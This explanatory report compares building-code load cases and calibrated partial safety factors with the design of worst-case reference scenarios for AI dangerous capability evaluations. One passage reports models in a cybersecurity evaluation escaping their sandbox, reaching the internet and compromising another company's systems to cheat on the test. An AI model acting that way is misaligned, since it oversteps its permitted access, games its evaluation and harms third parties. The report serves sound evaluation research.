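# Choosing worst-case reference scenarios for dangerous capability evaluations

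## What problem do design load cases solve, and do AI evaluations share it?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. AI developers run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and independent evaluators run others. There are few tests but practically endless ways to misuse a model. Evaluators could address this by judging every model against the same set of reference scenarios, which are fixed, written descriptions of severe situations. Each scenario would specify who is acting, what harm they are trying to cause, and what access, skill, money and time they have.

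Structural engineers already use a device of this kind. A building code prescribes a short list of situations, called load cases, that a designer must check by calculation, along with safety factors that leave room for error. Buildings rarely fall down, even though the code does not list everything that may happen to them in their lifetimes.

### Why engineers calculate instead of testing

A hoist manufacturer can load several hoists until they break and use the results to estimate what the rest of the batch will carry. A hospital's designer can't do this because there is only one hospital, and loading it until it collapsed would destroy it and show its strength against only one kind of load. NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, a short history of the American load standard by Bruce Ellingwood, the engineer who led its modern revision, says that civil engineering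 relies on computation rather than testing "because of the scale and uniqueness of typical civil projects". Engineers do break steel bars and single beams in laboratories, but they must calculate how the finished structure will behave from those results, and Ellingwood calls such calculations "no more than models of reality".

A bookshelf illustrates the calculation. Suppose a shelf on two brackets gives way at 150 kilograms, and ignore where on the shelf the weight sits. The weight on the shelf is the load, and the 150 kilograms it can bear is its resistance. The limit state is the boundary at which the two are equal and failure begins. Over the years the owner may put thousands of different things on the shelf, too many to check one by one. So the designer picks two severe situations, called load cases: a full row of heavy books, at 60 kilograms, and an adult who steps on the shelf to change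 a light bulb, at 85 kilograms. Neither is typical, but the designer picks them because a shelf that can bear each of these loads will also bear lighter ones, such as vases or a record collection.

The designer also wants some distance between the load and the limit state, since the next bracket off the production line may be weaker and the next adult heavier. The traditional way to get it is a single safety factor. With a factor of 5/3, the designer permits only 90 of the 150 kilograms, and both load cases pass. Now let the adult step on the shelf while it is full of books. The load is 145 kilograms, far above what the designer permitted and just short of collapse. Nobody listed that situation, and the margin happened to cover it; with a slightly worse bracket it would not have. (Codes deal with coincidences like this through load combinations, rules on which loads to assume together and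 at what share of their full value.)

The factor of 5/3 comes from real practice. According to NIST's history, until the 1960s standards writers chose such factors by value judgement, based on experience. They might require stresses to stay below 60% of the level at which steel yields, which implies a factor of 5/3, but no one knew what risk of failure remained. In 1980, Ellingwood and three colleagues replaced this approach with load requirements based on probability. They treated load and resistance as uncertain quantities, calculated the chance that resistance falls short of load, and aimed for a target value of that chance. Designers now apply several partial safety factors instead of one overall factor. Each multiplies a single load or strength to cover the uncertainty in that quantity alone.

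Ellingwood thinks the older method, relying on judgement, works well as long as the technology is stable or changes slowly and the profession has time to learn from experience. Much of that experience comes from collapses. In January 1978 the roof of the Hartford Civic Arena collapsed after a storm of snow and freezing rain, and investigators worked out what the snow and rain loads had been. Such investigations exposed weaknesses in the codes of the day. The short list of load cases gets much of its authority from structures that failed in public, where engineers could measure what had happened.

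### What developers want to find out before release

A developer that finds out too late what its model can do may have no remedy. This is clearest for open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that such a release is irreversible because users can copy the model, retrain it and remove its protections without the developer's knowledge. A developer that keeps the weights private can still withdraw access, though perhaps only after someone has done damage.

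Dangerous capability evaluations therefore inform decisions about safeguards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes "if-then" commitments that several developers have made. If a model proves able to give novices meaningful help in creating and deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer adds security measures, controls on deployment and real-time monitoring. The "if" part is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards or a halt. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) argues that evaluators must agree on the threshold while they design the test. A company with a finished model loses money for every week of delay, so it has a reason to dispute the threshold once the results are in.

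Safeguards are measures that stop people from using a model's abilities for harm. Developers filter inputs and outputs, check who holds an account, and train models to refuse certain requests. A model may therefore have a dangerous ability that an ordinary user cannot reach. To test for the ability itself, some evaluators use a "helpful-only" version of the model, one without the refusals, as Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) note in their agenda for AI safety research.

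Even when a model does not refuse, it may not show its full ability at the first attempt. Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools or further training to draw that ability out. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a case where it made a large difference. On a test of exploiting one common type of software flaw, GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded with 5% of the flaws. Other researchers then gave it a better scaffold, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work. Without any retraining, the model succeeded with 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and with all of them when it could try repeatedly. A low score may therefore reflect a weak model or weak elicitation, and evaluators cannot tell which from the score alone.

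Somebody also has to use a model's ability before it causes harm, and that person could have done some of the work without the model. Uplift is how much better people perform a harmful task with the model than without it. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), the baseline is the documents, search engines and ordinary software that a determined user already has. Evaluators measure uplift by comparing a group that works with the model to a control group that works without it. In a trial from March 2026 that Zhang describes, novices with access to several leading models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with internet search alone.

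*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, offers a useful analogy for why the same model can matter a great deal to one person and hardly at all to another. The harmful outcome is a gate high on a wall, and each actor starts with part of a ladder, made up of expertise, money, equipment, materials and accomplices. The model adds rungs, but a novice may gain many and still not reach the gate, while a well-equipped laboratory may need only one more to get there.

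### The harm and its stand-in

An evaluator cannot find out whether a model could help someone cause an epidemic or black out a city by letting someone try, because a successful test would itself be the catastrophe. Engineers face a different obstacle, which is that a hospital is too large and too much one of a kind to break. Evaluators therefore use proxy tasks, which are safer stand-ins for the harmful task, and infer from the results whether the model could help with the real one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, acknowledges how far apart the two can be. Evaluators cannot watch whether an amateur builds a bioweapon with a model's help, but they can check whether the model helps that amateur pass a multiple-choice test on a relevant laboratory process.

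Getting from one to the other takes several steps, and each is an assumption. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out some of these steps for cyberattacks, as part of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Evaluators choose proxy tasks, then a setup in which to measure them, and then obtain a result. For an attack on the power grid, the proxy task might be to break into a mock control system on an isolated practice network. The setup might be a person who asks the model questions in a chat window, or an autonomous agent that runs the model in a loop with its own tools. The template recommends evaluating the agent separately, since it could turn out more capable than the attacker using the chat window. A result such as "three successes in ten attempts" applies to one task in one setup. Whether it is informative about a real grid depends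 on how well the evaluators made each earlier choice.

Biology provides a case in which two stand-ins for the same kind of harm gave different answers. CSIS reports a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a step in virus work, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. It also reports a trial in which 153 participants did the physical laboratory work, and there the models, from mid-2025, made no significant difference to whether people completed a multi-stage task. Both results can be right. Writing a protocol is one rung and carrying it out is another. But an evaluator who had run only the first study would have been alarmed, one who had run only the second would have been reassured, and neither had observed the harm. (The second result also says little about the much stronger models of late 2026.)

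Making tests more realistic might shrink the gap, but it can also make them more dangerous, as an incident in July 2026 showed. OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. CSIS concludes that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises, and that after such containment failures evaluators should not try to make them do so.

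### The problem the two fields share

Engineers and AI evaluators both have to judge many situations by examining only a few. Random sampling, a familiar statistical way to do this, does not help much in either field. Barnett and Thiergart explain the difficulty in terms of a test set. If a model answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions correctly, one can predict that it will get about 60% right on further questions from that set. This prediction does not extend to attackers' tasks, because they are not drawn from the set.

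To choose load cases, the designer of the shelf looked for situations so severe that a shelf that survived them would also survive milder ones, rather than sampling from everything people put on shelves. This works because loads have an obvious order, in which eighty-five kilograms is worse than forty, whatever the forty kilograms consist of.

It is much less clear that AI misuse comes in such an order. Bengio and colleagues describe the abilities of current models as "jagged", meaning that a model may excel at a difficult task and fail at an apparently simpler one. Failing a hard test therefore doesn't prove that a model would fail easier ones. Attackers are hard to rank too. A state weapons laboratory is among the most powerful, but it may gain little from a model because it already has most of what it needs. In its safety policy, which Zhang quotes, Google DeepMind expects actors with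 low to medium resources to gain the most in the area of weapons of mass destruction. A list of only the strongest attackers could miss the people a model would help most. AI evaluation therefore shares the engineer's problem, but evaluators cannot simply assume that misuse has the ordering that makes the engineer's solution work.

### Whether an agreed list exists today

AI evaluation has no publicly agreed list of reference scenarios and no agreed safety factors. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that have published safety policies, but the policies do not describe the same attacker. When Zhang compared them in April 2026, one specified a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and a million dollars' worth of computing, others used only the terms "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and three described no attacker. *Toward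 Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) similarly criticizes industry thresholds because they often don't specify whether the person using the model is a novice or an expert.

AI developers also lack a common safety margin. *Safety Cases* (2024) argues that developers who rely on a model's inability to do harm must show a large margin of safety, because later improvements in tools may make the same model dangerous. Some developers keep a buffer between the test result that triggers an alarm and the threshold itself, measured in months or computing power, but each chooses its own. According to Bengio and colleagues, company frameworks typically lack the explicit quantitative risk thresholds used in aviation or nuclear power.

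Public bodies have begun to standardise how tests are conducted, which is separate from what they test. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first best-practice guidance from a network of government institutes in ten jurisdictions, covers how to define an objective, select existing tests, elicit abilities and keep records. It does not cover how to build a new evaluation or interpret the results, both of which a reference scenario would have to guide. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported in August that the US government had completed a framework for evaluating advanced models but had disclosed neither the document nor its metrics. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is working with developers on practices that "could later inform formal technical standards", according to its *Towards technical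 best practice for frontier AI development* (2026).

Listing frightening scenarios is easy, but it is harder to say what would have to exist for such a list to deserve trust, which is the subject of the rest of this report. The shelf's two load cases are credible because a heavier load is worse, people's weights are on record, someone has broken brackets of that type, and people notice when a shelf falls down. For AI, someone would have to show which scenarios cover which others, what resources real attackers have, and how a score on a stand-in relates to the harm it stands for, then derive a margin from the uncertainty in that relation. An organization would also need the authority to change the list when events prove it wrong, preferably before AI has a failure comparable to the Hartford roof collapse.

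## How does a building code reduce endless situations to a few load cases?

A shelf designer can pick two load cases by thinking about who will use the shelf, but the designer of an office block takes them from a standard written to work for thousands of buildings its writers would never see. In the United States, that standard is the American Society of Civil Engineers' ASCE 7. Its method goes back to load requirements that Ellingwood and three colleagues drew up in 1980 and the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) issued as Special Publication 577. The requirements entered the American standard in 1982 and, according to NIST's history, changed very little over the next two decades.

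A building code reduces everything that might happen to a building to about half a dozen combinations of loads. The code lists the kinds of load and sets a severe value for each. The designer looks up these values for the site, assigns the building to a class according to how bad its failure would be, adds up the loads in each combination, and makes every part strong enough for the worst total.

### Kinds of load and their characteristic values

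Dead load, the weight of the building itself, hardly changes over the years. Live load, the weight of people, furniture and goods, stays roughly constant for long periods and jumps when, say, a new tenant moves in. Most other loads come from snow, wind and earthquakes. Extreme winds and earthquakes pass so quickly that the National Bureau of Standards models them as isolated spikes.

Sorting things into kinds of load already removes most of the variety, because the code can give a number for live load without listing what people keep in offices.

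That number is the characteristic value, a deliberately severe figure that a code prescribes for design. For snow and wind, analysts take each year's highest load from weather records, fit a probability distribution to these peaks, and find the load that next year's peak has a 2% chance of exceeding. The American standard of 1972 defined its snow and wind loads this way, and BSI's *Eurocode — Basis of structural design* (2002), the British edition of the European code, uses the same 2% for climate loads.

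For live load, the 1980 report instead uses the average of the heaviest load a floor carries over fifty years, which depends on how much floor a column or beam supports. The formula is L = L₀ × (0.25 + 15/√A), where L₀ is the basic load for that type of room and A is the floor area, in square feet, that affects the column or beam. The result equals the full basic load at 400 square feet and falls to 40% of it at 10,000, because people and furniture rarely crowd an entire storey at once.

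When a load has no usable records, the Eurocode permits a nominal value, which experts set without a known distribution. For accidents such as explosions, it leaves the value to be set for each project.

### What a 50-year load is

Engineers call a load with a 2% chance of being exceeded in any year the 50-year load, because its return period, the average interval between years that exceed it, is 1/0.02 = 50 years. Despite the name, the chance of exceeding this load at least once in fifty years is about 64%. The chance of getting through one year without exceeding it is 0.98, so if the years are independent, the chance of getting through fifty is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

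Most buildings that stand for fifty years will therefore experience a load above the characteristic value, and they have to withstand it with a margin. Part of that margin comes from partial safety factors, such as the factor of 1.6 for snow loads in the 1980 report. The next section explains how engineers derived them. The 64% figure also assumes that each year's load is drawn independently from the same distribution, which becomes less accurate as the climate changes.

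### Sorting buildings by the consequences of failure

Society will tolerate a higher chance of collapse for a shed than for a hospital under the same snowfall. The International Code Council's *Demystifying Loads for Building Officials* (2024), a training course for people who check building plans, describes the four American risk categories. Category I covers buildings whose failure poses a low hazard to life, and Category II covers ordinary buildings. Category III includes most buildings meant for more than 5,000 people, and Category IV includes hospitals with emergency surgery.

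A building's category changes the size of the loads but leaves most of the list of load cases the same. ASCE 7 used to multiply the snow load by an importance factor, from 0.8 in Category I to 1.2 in Category IV. The current edition, from 2022, instead has a separate snow map for each category, but it still uses importance factors for earthquakes. European codes use consequence classes for a similar purpose, and the German building institute DIBt says the newest generation of these codes ties the permitted chance of failure more closely to those classes.

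### One extreme at a time

Adding the severe values of all the loads is the simplest way to combine them, and it would make the column safe. But the owner would be paying for a column strong enough to withstand the fullest floor, the deepest snow and the strongest gale of half a century all on the same day.

If the live load and the snow load each peak in one week of a fifty-year period, independently of each other, the chance that both peaks fall in the same week is about 1 in 2,600, because fifty years contain about 2,600 weeks. In most weeks the loads are far below their peaks. The figures in the 1980 report imply that a floor carries, on average, only about 24% of its basic live load at any given moment. Even the heaviest snow load in an average year is only about a fifth of the 50-year value.

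The National Bureau of Standards therefore adopted Turkstra's rule, named after the engineer Carl Turkstra. Under this rule, the greatest total load in a building's life occurs when one load is at its lifetime maximum and the others are at their values at that moment. The designer sets each changing load to its maximum in turn, adds the others at ordinary values as "companion actions", and keeps the worst result.

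The rule is an approximation, and it can err on the dangerous side. According to the Bureau's report, it understates the total when joint peaks are reasonably likely, or when two loads near their maximum add up to more than one maximum plus an ordinary value. Joint peaks are an obvious concern when loads share a cause, as with the snow and freezing rain that came in the same storm before the Hartford roof collapse. The report also considered a more refined model, but that model required data on how often each load changes and how often it is absent. Such data were rarely available, and the results were sensitive to the guesses that would have replaced them. The report adopted Turkstra's rule because it was simple, because theoretical work had found it accurate in many practical cases, and because real failures often happen when a single load becomes extreme.

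### One column, six combinations

Take a column that carries a dead load D of 100 kilonewtons (kN), roughly the weight of ten tonnes. The characteristic values of the other loads are 80 kN for live load (L), 40 kN for snow (S) and 30 kN for wind (W). The example leaves out earthquakes (E). These are the six combinations that the Bureau recommended in 1980, with the total that each gives for this column:

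| Combination | What is extreme | Total for the column |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4D | Dead load alone | 140 kN |
| 1.2D + 1.6L | Live load | 248 kN |
| 1.2D + 1.6S + (0.5L or 0.8W) | Snow | 224 kN |
| 1.2D + 1.3W + 0.5L | Wind | 199 kN |
| 1.2D + 1.5E + (0.5L or 0.2S) | Earthquake | – |
| 0.9D − (1.3W or 1.5E) | Wind or earthquake pulling against the dead load | 51 kN |

The combination with extreme live load governs, at 120 + 128 = 248 kN. The snow combination includes the larger of its two companion loads, here half the live load, for a total of 120 + 64 + 40 = 224 kN. If the designer added every load at its full factored value, the column would have to carry 120 + 128 + 64 + 39 = 351 kN, or 42% more than the governing combination.

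The column is better protected against several high loads coinciding than this comparison suggests. All four loads at their characteristic values, without multipliers, add up to 250 kN, almost exactly the load the column must be designed for under the governing combination. The rules for calculating the column's strength add a further reserve. A day with the 50-year snow, the 50-year wind and a very full floor would use up most of the margin for live load, but probably wouldn't cause the column to collapse.

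The companion shares were based on judgment as well as statistics. For earthquakes, the calculations gave a live load of about 0.2L, but this would often have been less than the average load on a real floor, so it was raised to 0.5L. Snow was found to be practically negligible during an earthquake, but 0.2S was still kept for places that have both snow and earthquakes.

The Canadian code of the time instead added the loads at full value and multiplied the sum by 0.7 if two changing loads acted together, or by 0.6 if there were three. This reduces every load by the same factor, including the one that does the damage. In a frame where wind bends a column while people and furniture press down on it, the Canadian method would count only 70% of the bending from the wind. Turkstra (1980) compared the two approaches and also preferred companion actions. The Bureau also considered the designer's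 workload. For dead, live, snow and wind loads, it counted 14 possible combinations under the Canadian format and 32 under a European one, but only four if the code named those that matter.

### When a lighter load is the worse one

The last row of the table reduces the dead load to 90% because wind can lift a roof or tip a tower, and the building's own weight then holds it down. The designer therefore has to allow for the building being lighter than the drawings suggest.

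A National Bureau of Standards report shows how a safety factor can mislead when two loads partly cancel. In its example, a tall structure is made of a material that can take 200 pounds per square inch (psi) of tension. The structure's weight compresses the base with 400 psi, and the design wind pulls on one side with 500 psi, which leaves a net tension of 100 psi and an apparent safety factor of two. But if the wind load rises by only 20%, the pull becomes 600 psi and the net tension reaches the material's limit of 200 psi. The report notes that engineers have attributed the failure of the Ferrybridge cooling towers in England to this kind of error.

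So the ranking from mild to severe that made the shelf easy to design works only when the loads push in the same direction. The International Code Council gives the example of a roof with a garden on it. Wet soil weighs more than dry soil, but the designer must consider both, because wind may lift the roof when the soil is dry. Codes therefore include an extra load combination for each direction in which a load can do harm.

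### How the current American standard differs

ASCE 7 still follows the same plan. The version that the International Code Council teaches has seven basic combinations, including 1.4D, 1.2D + 1.6L + 0.3S and 1.2D + 1.0S + L. Rain or a separate roof load can replace snow in these formulas. The live-load combination now includes some snow, and tornado loads have been added for buildings in the two highest risk categories.

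The multipliers on wind and snow have dropped to 1.0 because the margin has moved into the maps. NRCA's *Explanation of ASCE 7-05, ASCE 7-10, ASCE 7-16, and ASCE 7-22*, from the American roofing contractors' association, dates the change in wind factors and maps to the 2010 edition. Snow followed in 2022. If the new maps simply absorbed the old multipliers, the column in the example would have a snow load of 64 kN and a wind load of 39 kN. The live-load combination would still govern, at 120 + 128 + 19 = 267 kN.

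The new snow maps absorb the old multiplier and also account for differences in climate. Maguire, Bean and colleagues (2022), in *Ground Snow Loads for ASCE 7-22*, explain that a single factor of 1.6 on the 50-year load gave different levels of safety in different climates. In Minneapolis, snow arrives every winter and stays, so an extreme year is not so different from a typical one. In Baltimore, it usually melts between storms, but a series of heavy storms in unusual cold could pile it up. The highest loads on record in the two cities are similar. The old method required a ground snow load of 25 × 1.6 = 40 pounds per square foot in Baltimore, and the new map requires 60. For two example buildings there, the change added about 1% to the total cost.

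The new maps are designed to keep the chance of failure the same everywhere, at about 3 in 100,000 per year for an ordinary building. The return period of the characteristic value is therefore no longer fixed and varies from place to place.

### The Eurocode's design situations

Before defining load cases, European engineers ask what state the structure is in. The Eurocode distinguishes four kinds of design situation. Persistent situations are those of normal use, and transient ones are temporary, such as construction or repair. Accidental situations include fire, explosion, vehicle impact and the aftermath of a local failure, and seismic situations are earthquakes. Denton (2010), in *EN1990*, a training course on the code, says that these categories "draw together families of circumstances". A lorry crossing a highway bridge is part of a persistent situation, however heavy it is, because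 the bridge is meant to carry lorries.

For normal use, the Eurocode also lets one load lead while others accompany it. *Steel Buildings in Europe* gives the sums for a roof. With snow leading, the total is 1.35 times the permanent load plus 1.5 times the snow and 0.9 times the wind. With wind leading, the wind gets the 1.5 and the snow 0.75. By the same rules the example column, in an office building at low altitude, must carry 312 kN. (This does not make the European code stricter than the American one, since each compares its total with a strength calculated by its own rules.)

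An accidental load case combines a rare event, such as a fire, with ordinary loads. Because the event is already rare, the code adds no multipliers. During a fire, the column might have to carry its dead load and half the live load, with no snow or wind, for a total of 140 kN. The heat weakens the column, so even this reduced load can determine its design.

These figures come from the 2002 edition. BSI's *Eurocodes from European ambition to the next generation of structural standards* describes a changeover to a second generation of Eurocodes, with both generations in use until 2028.

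### Why a short list can be enough

Maguire and colleagues note that the weather records behind the list cover well under 150 years, and in many cases less than 50, while the target for an ordinary building is one failure in roughly 30,000 years. Nobody has measured the storm that such a building must withstand, so engineers extrapolate to it from ordinary winters measured at nearly 8,000 sites. As the Baltimore case shows, the result can depend heavily on the shape of the curve they fit. AI evaluators have no comparable yearly measurements of misuse to extrapolate from.

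The reduced values for companion actions assume that snowfall does not depend on how full the floor is. Someone who wanted the column to fail would pack the floor on the snowiest day of the century, and the calculated chance of 1 in 2,600 would no longer apply. The designer would then have to take the sum of 351 kN seriously. People who misuse AI models can choose their moment and combine their methods, so a code for AI would need a separate argument to justify the same reduction.

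Finally, each load case has to represent many milder situations, as it did for the shelf. The Eurocode requires the selected situations to be "sufficiently severe and varied" to cover all reasonably foreseeable conditions during construction and use. One severe total is enough for the column because the loads all press down on it and add up to a single force.

A part that can fail in more than one way needs more load cases. A beam that runs across several supports may sag most when people crowd alternate spans and the others are empty, so the designer checks that arrangement as well as a fully loaded floor. The load combinations in the 1980 report cover only buildings and similar structures, not traffic on bridges or pressure surges in nuclear reactors, and the report warns that unusual buildings may need others. Within those limits, the length of the list depends on how many ways the parts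 of a building can fail, so it stays short however many different things people bring inside.

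## Where do partial safety factors come from, and what do they leave out?

The office column had to carry 1.2 times its dead load plus 1.6 times its live load. Both multipliers come from the 1980 report that supplied the list of combinations. Ellingwood and his colleagues chose them to make new designs about as safe as existing ones.

### One factor for everything

Builders have probably always added extra strength, but numerical safety factors are fairly recent. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, traces the term to an 1858 book on mechanics by W. J. M. Rankine. In the 1860s the German railway engineer A. Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts in tension.

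By the middle of the twentieth century, each material had its own safety factor. In the United States, according to the National Bureau of Standards, designers could load common steel beams to 66% of the stress at which steel yields, which implies a factor of about 1.5. The limit for concrete was between 22.5% and 45% of its strength, and the limit for timber was 20% to 25% of the strength of small, flawless samples. These percentages reflected engineers' sense of how variable each material was.

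Even a well-judged single safety factor is flawed because it applies the same multiplier to loads that engineers know closely and loads they can hardly predict. The Bureau compares two concrete roofs designed for the same snow and the same permitted stresses, one a heavy slab on beams and the other a thin folded plate. Most of the load on the heavy roof is its own weight, which the designer can calculate from the drawings, so unexpectedly deep snow adds little to the total. Snow makes up most of the load on the thin roof, so that roof is more likely to fail, although both have the same safety factor.

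### The reliability index

To put a number on that difference, engineers describe the resistance R and the load effect Q (the force or bending that the loads cause in a part) each by an average and a relative scatter V, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. If V is 0.13 for the strength of a type of steel beam, about two thirds of such beams have a strength within 13% of the average. A part fails if its R is smaller than its Q.

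Suppose R and Q are both lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow the familiar bell curve. Then the logarithm of R/Q follows a bell curve too, and failure occurs whenever it falls below zero. Its average is roughly ln(mean R / mean Q), and its standard deviation is roughly √(VR² + VQ²). Dividing one by the other gives the number of standard deviations between the average case and failure:

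β ≈ ln(mean R / mean Q) / √(VR² + VQ²)

This number is the reliability index, beta. A table of the normal distribution converts it into a chance of failure. In the range that matters for buildings, each extra unit of beta makes failure at least ten times less likely.

Suppose a beam's average strength is twice the average heaviest load it will face in fifty years, with VR = 0.13 and VQ = 0.20. The logarithm of 2 is 0.693 and the square root of VR² + VQ² is 0.239, so beta, the first divided by the second, is about 2.9. The chance of failure over the fifty years is then about 1 in 550. Raising beta to 3.8, or about a 1 in 14,000 chance of failure, requires an average strength about 2.5 times the average heaviest load.

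If the load is twice as erratic (VQ = 0.40), the same beta of 3.8 requires a ratio of about 4.9 by the short formula, or 4.4 by the exact lognormal calculation. The short formula is accurate only for a scatter below about 0.30. With a ratio of 2.5, the beam would have about a 1% chance of failure under this load.

The Bureau puts the scatter of dead load at 0.10 and that of the heaviest snow in fifty years at 0.26. In this comparison, both roofs have an average strength of twice their average load and the same scatter in strength as the beam. If 80% of the load is the roof's own weight, beta is 4.3 and the chance of failure is about 1 in 115,000. If 80% is snow, beta is 2.8 and the chance of failure is about 1 in 410, nearly 300 times as high.

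Real specifications were uneven in the same way. The American steel specification of 1978 let designers choose between two methods. Galambos, in *Load and Resistance Factor Design*, used both to design a floor beam spanning two 28-foot bays. The older method, which sets a single limit on stress, gave a beam weighing 62 pounds per foot with a beta of 5.6. The other method, based on the load at which the whole beam gives way, gave a beam weighing 50 pounds per foot with a beta of 3.5. Going by these betas, the lighter beam is thousands of times more likely to fail.

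### Splitting the margin

Code writers calculate beta for designers and turn the result into factors. To do so, they must decide how much of the overall ratio to assign to the strength and how much to the load.

When a beam fails by ordinary bad luck, it is most likely a fairly weak beam under a fairly heavy load. An extremely weak beam under an average load would fail too, but that happens less often. Code writers look for the most likely combination of strength and load at which failure begins, which the Bureau calls the checking point, and they set the factors so that the designer checks the structure there. In the lognormal case the split is simple:

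- divide the average strength by exp(β × VR² / √(VR² + VQ²))
- multiply the average load by exp(β × VQ² / √(VR² + VQ²))

For the beam with a beta of 3.8, this means dividing the strength by 1.31 and multiplying the load by 1.89. Together, the two factors give the overall ratio of 2.5. The load gets the larger factor because its scatter is larger.

These factors apply to averages, whereas codes prescribe characteristic values, which already contain some margin. If the code's load is 1.25 times the average load, the load factor falls to 1.89/1.25, or about 1.5. The Bureau found that steel beams are on average 7% stronger than their nominal strength, so the designer multiplies the nominal strength by 1.07/1.31, or about 0.82. A partial factor therefore means little without the definition of the value it multiplies.

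When there are several loads, each gets its own factor in the same way. European practice divides the margin further. Nadolski, Rózsás and Sýkora (2019), in *Calibrating Partial Factors*, write the factor on strength as the product of two smaller factors, one for variation in the material and one for errors in the strength formula and in the dimensions of the part. The factor on a changing load, such as snow, is the product of three smaller factors.

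Ideally, the factor on snow would also rise with snow's share of the total load, because the variability of snow then has the most effect on safety. A former Hungarian standard varied the factor this way, from 1.40 to 1.75. The American and European codes use fixed factors, which are simpler but leave some designs safer than others.

### Calibration to existing buildings

The formula shows how to reach a chosen beta, but someone still has to choose it. The Bureau chose by calibration, which means setting the factors so that new designs match a standard of reliability, in this case that of designs the profession already accepted. Its team took typical parts of buildings in steel, concrete, aluminium, timber and masonry, designed them by the codes of the day, and calculated beta for each. The results varied widely:

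| Part designed by the codes of the late 1970s | Typical beta |
|---|---|
| Brick wall in compression, inspected workmanship | 7.4 |
| The same wall, uninspected workmanship | 4.7 |
| Concrete beam, dead and live load | 2.8 |
| Steel beam, dead and live load | 2.5 |
| Concrete beam in shear, minimum reinforcement | 2.0 |
| Steel beam, earthquake in Boston | 2.0 |
| Steel beam, earthquake in Los Angeles | 1.5 |

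The team settled on three fifty-year targets from many such results: 3.0 for dead load with live load or snow, 2.5 when wind was included, and 1.75 for earthquakes. Taken literally, these targets mean failure probabilities of about 1 in 740, 1 in 160 and 1 in 25.

"Failure" here means that a single part reaches a limit state, which need not cause a collapse, so the last figure doesn't predict that one building in 25 will collapse. The Bureau also calls these probabilities "notional", because the data behind them are too limited for anything beyond comparing one design with another.

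For each mix of loads, the team then calculated the strength that would meet the target exactly. It chose the factors that came closest to these strengths across all the mixes, weighting each mix by how common it was thought to be. The weights were best estimates based on little data.

The team used judgement again when it set the final factors. The best factor for dead load was about 1.1, but the team doubted that engineers would accept a number that low, so it chose 1.2. For live load, the best factor ranged from about 1.6 to 2.1 for steel and reinforced concrete beams, and was as high as 4.1 for one type of brick wall. Different load factors for each material would have caused confusion in buildings that combine several, so the team looked for a single value. Both 1.6 and 1.7 worked, and it chose 1.6 because this left the committees for steel, concrete and timber more freedom to set their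 own factors on strength.

Calibration is deliberately circular. The Bureau wanted the new rules to produce designs "essentially the same, in an overall sense", as the old ones, because it thought that codes should change cautiously. The circularity also usefully makes errors in the assumed scatter partly cancel out. Suppose an accepted design has a strength-to-load ratio of 2. If analysts put VQ at 0.20, they calculate a beta of 2.9, and if they put it at 0.30, they get 2.1. Whichever value they adopt as the target, a new design of the same kind needs a ratio of 2 to meet it.

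Calibrating to past practice only works for designs that resemble the old ones, and it carries over whatever past practice got wrong. The low betas for wind and earthquakes, for example, come from a traditional rule that let designers raise the permitted stress by a third when those loads were present. The Bureau thought the true reliability might be higher than calculated, since cladding and neighbouring parts share the load. It invited the profession to either justify the lower level or raise it, and kept that level in the meantime, partly because buildings did not seem to have problems.

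A record of few collapses is weak evidence that buildings can withstand earthquakes, because a city that has not yet had a severe earthquake will have few collapses whether its buildings have a reliability index (beta) of 1.75 or 3. Calibrating safety factors requires a set of designs that have been through the conditions in question, and AI evaluators have no such set for severe misuse.

### The European target

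For structures whose failure would have medium consequences, the Eurocode recommends a target beta of 3.8 over fifty years, or 4.7 over one year. These are nearly the same requirement. A beta of 4.7 means a chance of failure of about 1.3 in a million per year, which adds up over fifty years to roughly the 1 in 14,000 implied by a beta of 3.8.

Betas can be compared fairly only if they are calculated with the same assumed scatter and shape of curve, so the European 3.8 may not be as much stricter than the American 3.0 of 1980 as it looks. Nadolski and colleagues quote a warning about this from the international standard ISO 2394, which sets its own targets.

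Researchers disagree about whether European designs reach the target of 3.8. Nadolski and colleagues calculated that the recommended factors fall short of it for steel parts in Central European conditions. Meinen and Steenbergen, in *Reliability levels obtained by Eurocode partial factor design*, examined many structural parts in several materials. To even out the reliability levels, they suggest lowering the factor on self-weight for materials that vary little and slightly raising the factors on wind and snow.

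Formichi, Landi and Croce (2025), in *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors for permanent and variable loads*, reach a different conclusion because they also count the margin in wind and snow maps, which in several countries show higher loads than the weather records alone would justify. With this margin included, designs meet the target. If code writers ignored it and raised the factors, they would require extra steel and concrete for safety the maps already provide. Analysts who disagree about the factors may therefore agree on how safe the buildings are, and differ only on which hidden reserves to count.

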